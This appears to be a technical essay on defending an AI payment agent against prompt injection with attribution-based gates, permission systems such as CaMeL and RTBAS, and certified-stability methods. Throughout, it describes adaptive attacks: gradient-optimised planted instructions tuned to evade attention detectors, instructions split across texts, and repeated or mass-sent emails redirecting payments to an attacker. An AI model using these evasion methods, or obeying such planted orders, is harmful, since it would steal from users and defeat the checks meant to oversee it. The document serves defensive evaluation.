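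All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to get the agent to visit a particular website. An agent may reasonably look up a page for more information, so the attacker's search could remove the commands and leave only a hint that the page was relevant. The agent then also made the visit in the replay, where AttriGuard had weakened the outside text, so the gate allowed it. The 6.6% average therefore combines very different success rates for different goals, and the rate is probably higher for agents that often follow links. A planted account number that looks like an ordinary correction to an invoice might exploit the same weakness, but none of the successful attacks in this test did this.

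PromptLocate's row shows that an optimised attack is not necessarily adaptive. Geng and colleagues used GCG, a search that uses the model's gradients to choose better tokens, to make the planted instruction more persuasive to the main model, but they did not optimise it against PromptLocate. Attack success rates were low, but PromptLocate also removed a lot of innocent text. On a task that involved finding the right passage, utility with no attack fell from 100% to 27%. Deleting most of a document will stop many attacks, so an adaptive result means little without the same system's utility.

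Wang and colleagues also tested AttnTrace against an attack that split an instruction into four pieces and scattered them through a long text. They removed the user's instruction for this test because current models otherwise tended to resist the attack. With its usual limit of five reported texts, AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the pieces, depending on the dataset. Raising the limit to ten increased this to between 88% and 98%, but more than half of the reported texts then contained none of the pieces. The pieces came from a template and were not optimised against AttnTrace.

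### Does hiding from attribution weaken the attack?

Developers of these defences often argue that an attacker cannot make a planted instruction both effective and hard to detect. Geng and colleagues argue that the more strongly an instruction compels a model to follow it, the more attention it attracts and the more likely PISanitizer is to delete it.

The claim can be stated precisely. Let $s(u)$ be the suspicion score of an attack text $u$ and $\tau$ the gate's threshold. The best possible attack on the gate succeeds with probability

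$$S(\tau) = \max_{u:\, s(u) \le \tau} \Pr(\text{harmful action} \mid u).$$

The dilemma is real if $S(\tau)$ is small at a threshold that still lets legitimate actions through. Each text an attacker finds gives a lower bound on $S(\tau)$, but a failed search gives no upper bound because it may have missed a better text. An upper bound requires a proof, and none of these four defences has one that covers every possible text.

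A failed search can still be good evidence, depending on what else the search could do. In AttnTrace's test, which is the most favourable to the claim, hiding the planted text did seem to conflict with making it effective. Before any optimisation, the text produced the attacker's answer 90% of the time. When the search optimised the tokens before the instruction solely to reduce attention, success fell to 28%. When it optimised them both to reduce attention and to produce the attacker's answer, success was 94%, but average attention stayed at least about three times the level typical of innocent text.

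But the search lowered the average attention over the whole planted text, while AttnTrace uses only the five tokens with the highest attention. Suppose a planted text has 100 tokens, of which five have an attention weight of 0.020 and the rest 0.001. The average is about 0.002. If the search cuts the 95 small weights to zero, the average falls by almost half, but the five-token score is still 0.020. A search could therefore make good progress on its own objective without lowering the AttnTrace score at all. The researchers did make the attack easier in another way, by using attention from only one layer, which left the attacker less to evade.

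PISanitizer's result is weaker evidence. An ordinary, unoptimised planted instruction succeeded 66% of the time on the undefended model, and a search for effectiveness alone raised this to 96%. A search for both effectiveness and low attention reached only 62%, and PISanitizer stopped all of the resulting attacks. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the combined objective was difficult to optimise. After 500 steps, the search had produced texts no more effective than the ordinary instruction it could have started from, so its failure may show only that the optimiser was weak. A search for low attention alone produced texts that also succeeded 62% of the time without the defence, and 4% with it. In that experiment, trying to hide did not make the attack much less effective on the undefended model.

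BASIS provides a counterexample, in which an attacker with full access made attacks both more effective and harder to detect. Ordinary attacks succeeded 10% of the time on the undefended model, and the defence missed 6% of those successes, so 0.6% of attacks both succeeded and escaped detection. A GCG search against the classifier that predicts obedience produced attacks that worked 90% of the time, and the defence missed 27% of them. This raised the overall rate to 24%, or 12 attacks out of 50, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 38%. Most of the fortyfold increase came from making the attacks more effective.

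The same test shows how much the measured result depends on the optimiser. AutoDAN, a search that evolves readable text, also targeted the obedience classifier. All 50 of its attacks worked on the undefended model, but BASIS caught every one. A developer who had tried only AutoDAN would have reported an attack success rate of zero.

AttriGuard's test includes an experimental control, which most of the attention tests lack. The same kind of search succeeded in 6.6% of cases against AttriGuard and 82.0% against MELON, so it was capable of breaking a defence. Extending the search from 200 to 500 attempts produced no new successes against AttriGuard but five more against MELON. This is fairly strong evidence that most of the AttriGuard cases were hard for that kind of search. It doesn't show that hiding always weakens an attack. In the successful cases against AttriGuard, the attacker removed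 the commands and the agent still visited the website because the visit fitted the user's task.

A builder should therefore take a failed search seriously if:

- the search can achieve the harmful action alone and a low score alone
- it targets the exact score the gate uses
- it starts from several different texts and stops improving well before the budget ends
- it succeeds against another defence that is known to be weak
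- at least one quite different search method also fails.

If the search can't achieve even one of the goals separately, its failure to achieve both isn't evidence that they conflict. The tester should also vary the weight on each goal and plot the best success rate found at each suspicion score, because a search with only one weighting can neglect one of the goals.

### Repeated attempts

A low success rate can still be dangerous when an attempt costs no more than an email. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

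$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With a 5% chance per attempt, 20 attempts give $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because they usually meet the same model, gate and kind of request. Suppose 5% of payment requests are always vulnerable and the others never are. The average success rate is 5%, and an attacker who sends 20 emails about one request also has a 5% chance of success. If half the requests are safe and the other half give each attempt a 10% chance, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is 44%. As long as each request's chance stays fixed from one attempt to the next, an average success rate of 5% gives between a 5% and a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

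AttriGuard's results look more like what we would expect if only a few requests were vulnerable. If every attempt in every case had the same independent chance of success, a success rate of 6.6% after 200 attempts would imply about 16% after 500, or five or six more successes, but the additional 300 attempts produced none. Half of the successes came within the first six attempts, so more attempts of the same kind were mostly spent on cases that the search couldn't break.

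Attackers who learn from blocked attempts can do better than the formula suggests. Suppose each of the first five attempts has a 5% chance of success, and the attacker then uses what the gate blocked to raise the chance to 10% for each of the rest. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 84%. This is one reason to limit what a blocked sender can find out.

An attacker can also send the same text once to each of many users. If the text works on 5% of users' agents, sending it to 1,000 people will succeed about 50 times, and no user will see repeated attempts. Testers should therefore try each successful text on new tasks and accounts.

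The test report should give the success rate for a single attempt, the share of cases that the attacker breaks within the full budget of attempts, and the share of new cases on which the same attack text works. The builder can then estimate the effect of limiting attempts. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, stopping the attacker after three attempts instead of 20 would reduce the chance of at least one success from 64% to 14%. The limit has to apply to the user's account or the pending payment, because an attacker can easily send each email from a new address. But a limit that freezes the payment also lets the attacker stop Alice from being paid, so the tester should attack the limit as well.

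## Requirements before an attribution score may block an action

Before an attribution score blocks real payments, the builder should decide which test results would show that the score isn't ready. The table gives six requirements for the payment agent, each with a reason and a test that the control could fail.

| Requirement | Reason | Pass test |
|---|---|---|
| The score is faithful on the deployed task. | A detector that works on one dataset can do little better than chance on another. | In attacks that succeeded against this agent, the gate flags the planted text, and removing that text stops the payment. |
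| The verdict survives hostile changes. | The attacker chooses the wording. | Rewording or moving a text doesn't change the verdict if the payment stays the same. An adaptive attack succeeds less often than a limit set in advance. |
| Redundant causes don't hide one another. | When two texts carry the same order, removing either changes almost nothing. | The gate catches orders that an attacker has copied or split across several texts as often as single ones. |
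| Something other than the score establishes authority. | A legitimate tool can be the main cause of an authorised payment. | The verdict is the same whether the user or the bank's tool supplies Alice's number, and it changes if the recipient does. |
| Every privileged call goes through the gate. | A retry or an error can follow a path that has no check. | Every transfer in the bank's log has an approval for that amount and account. |
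| A missing or uncertain score has a safe result. | Scoring software can time out, and an attacker may be able to make it do so. | With the scorer switched off, no money moves, and Alice's payment waits for another check. |

Each test needs enough cases. If a gate catches all of 59 attacks drawn at random from a collection, the builder can be 95% confident that the gate misses fewer than 5% of attacks in that collection. Showing a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence requires 299 attacks without a miss.

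Existing gates can fail the authority test. Ahad and colleagues changed only the source of a needed value, and a gate with CausalArmor's measure and a threshold of zero switched from allowing the authorised action to flagging it in 20 of 24 cases with Llama as the scoring model and 18 of 24 with Gemma. No case changed in the other direction.

The coverage test has to include what happens after a block. The unchecked calls in AttriGuard appeared only after an intervention had returned only empty results. Of 210 defended runs, 44 reached that state, and 22 of those then ran tools in it. A test that stopped at the first block would have missed the fault. The safest place for the check is the payment service, which can refuse any transfer without an approval naming the exact amount and account.

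Good results on ordinary traffic can't replace the faithfulness test. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove this with two models that differ only in the weight they give to one input. That input is always zero in the test data, so the models give identical outputs and have the same accuracy and calibration. Their outputs differ once the input becomes active, as when an email contains a hidden trigger phrase. The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not how common they are. If a builder can reach a model only through an API, Shakhovska and colleagues suggest moving certification to someone with access to the weights, such as an outside auditor.

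### What random noise can certify

A proof that ruled out every hostile change would make the second requirement easier to meet. Certified stability offers such proofs, but only for changes up to a stated size.

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and keeps only the conclusions that most copies share. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, apply it to heatmaps. For each noisy copy, they mark which pixels fall in the top K% by attribution. A pixel counts as important if it is in the top group with a probability above a threshold $\tau$, and as unimportant if it is outside the group with a probability above $\tau$. Otherwise the method abstains. Any pixel with a verdict keeps it for every change to the image shorter than

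$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the settings in most of their tests, $R$ is 0.15 × 0.674, or 0.10.

A change of length 0.10 is very small for these images, which have 150,528 values each. If the values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, each value moves by less than a tenth of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Ghorbani and colleagues let their attacker move every value by eight steps, which makes a change about 120 times as long as this certificate covers.

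Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on 100 images. At the input layer, the gradient and backpropagation methods had almost no pixels certified as stable, except for layer-wise relevance propagation. RISE, which masks random areas of the image and averages the effects, had the most. At the last layer of one classifier, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation did extremely well, but only because they drew nearly the same grid pattern every time. Their maps located the right object about as well as chance, so an attribution can be certified as stable without explaining anything.

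The certificate also addresses false blame more than false clearance. It prevents a small change from moving the heatmap, but an attacker who wants Mallory's payment approved would benefit from an unchanged heatmap.

### Certificates from masking

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) certifies that a prediction stays the same when other features are added back to the ones an explanation names. Without such a guarantee, adding features often does change the prediction. In one example from *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), three extra patches of an image changed a classifier's answer from a loggerhead turtle to a coral reef.

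Multiplicative smoothing makes many copies of the input, keeps each feature with probability $\lambda$, and averages the model's answers. One feature appears in only a share $\lambda$ of the copies, so adding it can move any averaged probability by at most $\lambda$. If the leading answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the answer stays the same when anyone adds up to

$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda}$$

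features. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.25, $p_A$ is 0.80 and $p_B$ is 0.10. Each added feature can close the gap by at most 0.50, so the gap of 0.70 survives one addition but perhaps not two. The formula gives 1.4. Since the gap can't exceed 1, this setting never certifies more than two features. A smaller $\lambda$ certifies more, but it hides more of the input and makes the model less accurate.

This would affect an agent more than an image classifier, because the agent's record often contains what it needs in only one place. With $\lambda$ at 0.25 and independent masks, the user's request and the bank's record both survive in one of 16 masked copies on average. The smoothed agent would therefore rarely propose to pay Alice, and a certificate for the smoothed agent doesn't cover the original.

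Jin and colleagues avoid this by sampling the original model. They add random sets of up to $r$ features and measure how often the prediction holds. To estimate that rate within $\varepsilon$, with a chance $\delta$ of being wrong, takes

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, or 738 for an error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. In their tests on images, explanations from LIME and SHAP were more stable than those from gradient methods. On short texts, the methods were hard to tell apart.

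Random sampling is a weakness for security because it can miss a rare combination of texts that an attacker would look for. Suppose an explanation names two of the 40 texts in the agent's record. There are 9,178 ways to add at most three of the other 38. If exactly one of these combinations changes the payment, 299 random samples have about a 3% chance of including it.

### A certificate for changed words, and why emails escape it

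The newest result, *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026), is closer to what a gate requires. It considers an attacker who tries to alter a classifier's answer by changing a few words while keeping those words' scores low. The classifier answers for many copies of a text, each with most of its words masked, and returns the most common answer. A word's score depends on how many of the copies that leave it unmasked produced that answer.

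An attacker who overturns the vote by changing one word will find it difficult to hide that word. Suppose a text has 100 words, each copy keeps 20, and 60% of the copies vote "harmful". Only 20% of the copies contain the changed word, so the attacker has to switch more than half of those to overturn the vote. If those copies also started at 60% "harmful", about 90% of them now vote "harmless", compared with about half of all copies, which makes the changed word stand out.

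Wang and Jia's method guarantees that at least a certain number of the words an attacker changed appear among the top-ranked ones. The guarantee weakens as the attacker changes more words. In tests on film reviews that an attack had altered, removing the top-ranked 10% of words changed the classifier's answer 98% of the time.

This could help protect a small classifier inside a gate, such as one that decides whether a short message contains an order. But the proof is based on the number of changes to an original text, and an email from a stranger has no original because the attacker wrote all of it. The agent itself would also struggle to make a payment if it could see only a fifth of the words in its record.

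All these certificates measure the size of a change in a way that doesn't fit language. Replacing a few digits in an account number is a tiny edit that sends the money to somebody else, while rewriting every sentence around the number may change nothing important. Certificates based on noise have a further problem. Models represent tokens as lists of numbers, and a small step from one token may not reach any other, so the certified region could contain no alternative email. For the payment agent, a certificate is useful evidence about one component, but it can't replace testing the whole system with an adaptive attack.

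### Agreement between several methods

Requiring several attribution methods to agree, as an easier alternative to a proof, helps only if the methods can fail separately, and some can't. Sarpong and Commey list methods that are mathematically the same under certain conditions. One form of layer-wise relevance propagation equals gradient times input on simple networks without bias terms, and DeepLIFT, another backpropagation method, approaches integrated gradients as the changes in the input get smaller. When two such methods agree, the builder learns little more than from using one of them.

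Agreement between attribution methods doesn't mean their explanations are stable. Jin and colleagues show an image for which LIME and SHAP chose largely the same patches, yet one explanation was much more stable than the other.

Methods that work quite differently can also fail on the same cases. Leave-one-out and gradient scores both did badly when TracLLM's developers planted five copies of an instruction. Any faithful measure of influence will show that the bank's tool helped cause Alice's payment, so adding more such measures won't help the builder determine who had authority.

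The rule for combining two methods' results also affects security. Suppose each method misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate payments. If either flag stops the payment, the pair misses 0% to 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% to 10% of legitimate payments. If the gate needs both flags, the pair misses 10% to 20% of attacks. An attacker will push the result towards the worse end of the range in each case. A builder who adds a second method for security should therefore let either one hold the payment, and should pick methods that change different parts of the input. For example, AttriGuard weakens the outside text, while MELON removes the user's request.

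### CaMeL and programmable permissions

Some controls limit what untrusted text can do instead of measuring its influence. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay Alice the amount on her latest invoice. CaMeL gives this request to a planning model that never sees outside text. The planning model writes a short Python program that finds Alice's account and the invoice, reads the amount and makes the payment. A second model reads the invoice, but *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that it has no access to tools. If the invoice contains an instruction to pay Mallory, only this second model sees it, and it might return a wrong amount but can't add a transfer.

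*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the models doesn't by itself protect the values in a legitimate call. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy receives the call, its arguments and these records, and returns "allow" or "deny". The policies are ordinary Python functions, so the builder can program detailed permissions. A policy might require that a recipient's account number come from the bank's saved contacts. It would reject a number from an invoice, however persuasive the invoice was, but it couldn't tell whether the amount was correct.

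A simpler form of permission removes tools that the task doesn't need. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested AgentDojo's version, in which a language model chooses the tools. This filter slightly raised utility when there was no attack, and it cut the agent's running cost on bank tasks by about 40%. But a payment task needs the payment tool, so the filter can't stop an attacker who changes only the recipient.

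CaMeL's main drawback is that it writes its program before the agent has read anything, so it handles some tasks badly, especially those where the next step depends on what an email contains. Estimates of how much this hurts performance differ. He et al., who developed a rival system, measured a loss of about 20% in utility and about five times as many tokens. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

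### How RTBAS uses attribution to spread labels

Information-flow control, an older idea from computer security, gives every piece of data a label, such as "trusted" or "untrusted". Anything computed from several pieces gets the strictest of their labels. Rules set which labels are allowed for each action.

In an agent, the model reads everything in its record before each step, so one untrusted email would make every later action untrusted. RTBAS, which Zhong, Chen and colleagues designed for agents, uses attribution to prevent this. Before the agent's next step, a screener selects the texts that the step depends on. One version of the screener is a judge that reads the record. The other has the agent draft its next message, measures attention with a small open model, and feeds the results to a trained network. RTBAS then combines the labels of the selected texts:

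$$\ell = \bigsqcup_{m \in D} \ell(m),$$

where $D$ is the set of selected texts, $\ell(m)$ is the label of text $m$ and the large symbol means "the least strict label that covers them all". RTBAS hides every text whose label $\ell$ doesn't cover, and the agent chooses its action from what remains. If the action's rule doesn't accept $\ell$, the user has to confirm.

Hiding text is essential because the screener makes mistakes. The attention version was right on 81% of held-out examples. The table shows what happens when the screener misses something. The request and the bank's record are trusted, and all emails and invoices are untrusted.

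| What the screener selects | What the agent sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the bank's record, but not the planted email | Only trusted text | The agent can't obey the planted order, and it pays Alice. |
| The request and a supplier's invoice, but not the planted email | Everything, including the planted email | The planted order may work on the agent, but any payment needs the user's approval. |
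| The request, but not the invoice that states the amount | Only trusted text | The agent doesn't know how much to pay, and the task fails. |

If a dependency is missed, the task therefore fails or the user has to answer an extra question, but the security guarantee still holds. It wouldn't hold without the hiding step: in the first row, the agent would still read the planted email, the payment to Mallory would be labeled "trusted", and the agent would send the money without asking the user.

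One line of the published pseudocode is probably a misprint, and a builder should check it. Before the agent writes its reply to the user, the procedure prepares a version of the record with the restricted texts hidden, but then passes the full record to the model. Under the paper's definitions, the model should receive the version with those texts hidden. If software followed the line as printed, one missed dependency could put an attacker's words into the record under a "trusted" label, and later steps would rely on them.

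The guarantee also depends on the original labels. RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its stated policy, but in one test case it did not track a possible injection because the labels treated the text containing it as the user's own. A false account number in the bank's trusted records would get through in the same way. An attacker who gets the planted email selected can also cause the user to be asked to approve a theft, and the user may do so from habit.

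The table compares the costs. The utility figures are for tasks without an attack, and all the attacks were fixed ones.

| Control | Successful attacks | Utility | Cost relative to no defence | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0% | About 20% lower | About 5 times the tokens | He and colleagues, developers of AttriGuard |
| AttriGuard | 0% | About 3% lower | About 2 times the tokens | He and colleagues, its developers |
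| RTBAS with a judge | None that broke the policy | 10% lower | 2.2 times the price on bank tasks | Zhong and colleagues, its developers |
| RTBAS with attention | None that broke the policy | 7.4% lower | 1.9 times the price on bank tasks | Zhong and colleagues, its developers |

RTBAS did worst on Slack tasks because many of them act on text from untrusted websites. Utility on these tasks fell to 33% with attention and 22% with the judge. The tests skipped every call that would have needed confirmation. Real users could let some of those tasks succeed by approving the calls, but they could also approve an attack.

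### Closer checks or the final word

The best case for letting attribution decide whether to block an action comes from He and colleagues. Testing what caused an action doesn't depend on an attack's wording, and it lets the agent keep adapting to what it reads, which CaMeL's fixed plan restricts. AttriGuard's low overhead and resistance to adaptive attacks support their argument. But they say AttriGuard isn't provably robust, because the agent still reads outside text while planning.

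The other position is that attribution should only decide which actions get a closer look. A wrong flag then leads only to a few seconds' delay or a second opinion. Ahad and colleagues' results favour this view, since a score that flags Alice's payment because the bank supplied her number should not be able to cancel the payment. But a failure to flag an action is still final, because the action then goes ahead without the closer check. Most of the unauthorised calls in their AttriGuard test got past the judge this way.

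The evidence supports using attribution to add checks beyond the minimum that every privileged action gets regardless of its score. For example, a high score on outside text can be grounds for holding a payment, but a low score shouldn't be enough to release one. RTBAS shows another good use, in which the builder designs the system so that an attribution error makes the agent less useful rather than less safe.

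### The requirements applied to the payment agent

For the payment agent, the minimum can be a permission check in ordinary code. The recipient must be the person the user named, and the account number must come from the saved contacts, which outside text can't change. The user confirms any new account once. This rule treats Alice's payment the same whether the user typed her number or the bank supplied it, and it rejects Mallory's number no matter how many emails repeat it.

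Attribution is more useful for details that the user has left to outside text. If the user says "pay Alice what she's owed", a rule can cap the amount but can't determine the right one. Removing texts one at a time, and then in groups, can show whether the figure came from Alice's invoice or from another email. If it came from elsewhere, or if the scores are too close to identify the source, the gate holds the payment and a judge reads the texts. If that review is also inconclusive, the user sees the amount and its source. An attacker could exploit these checks to delay Alice's payment, so the builder should measure how many legitimate payments are still waiting after an hour under attack.

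A false number that was already in the saved contacts would still pass every one of these checks.

Until the gate has passed all six tests on this agent, it can run in a recording mode, without the power to stop anything. It scores each payment and records what it would have done, and the builder compares those decisions with what the users had authorised. Whenever the agent's model, its tools or the scoring model changes, the gate needs to return to recording mode until it passes all six tests again.
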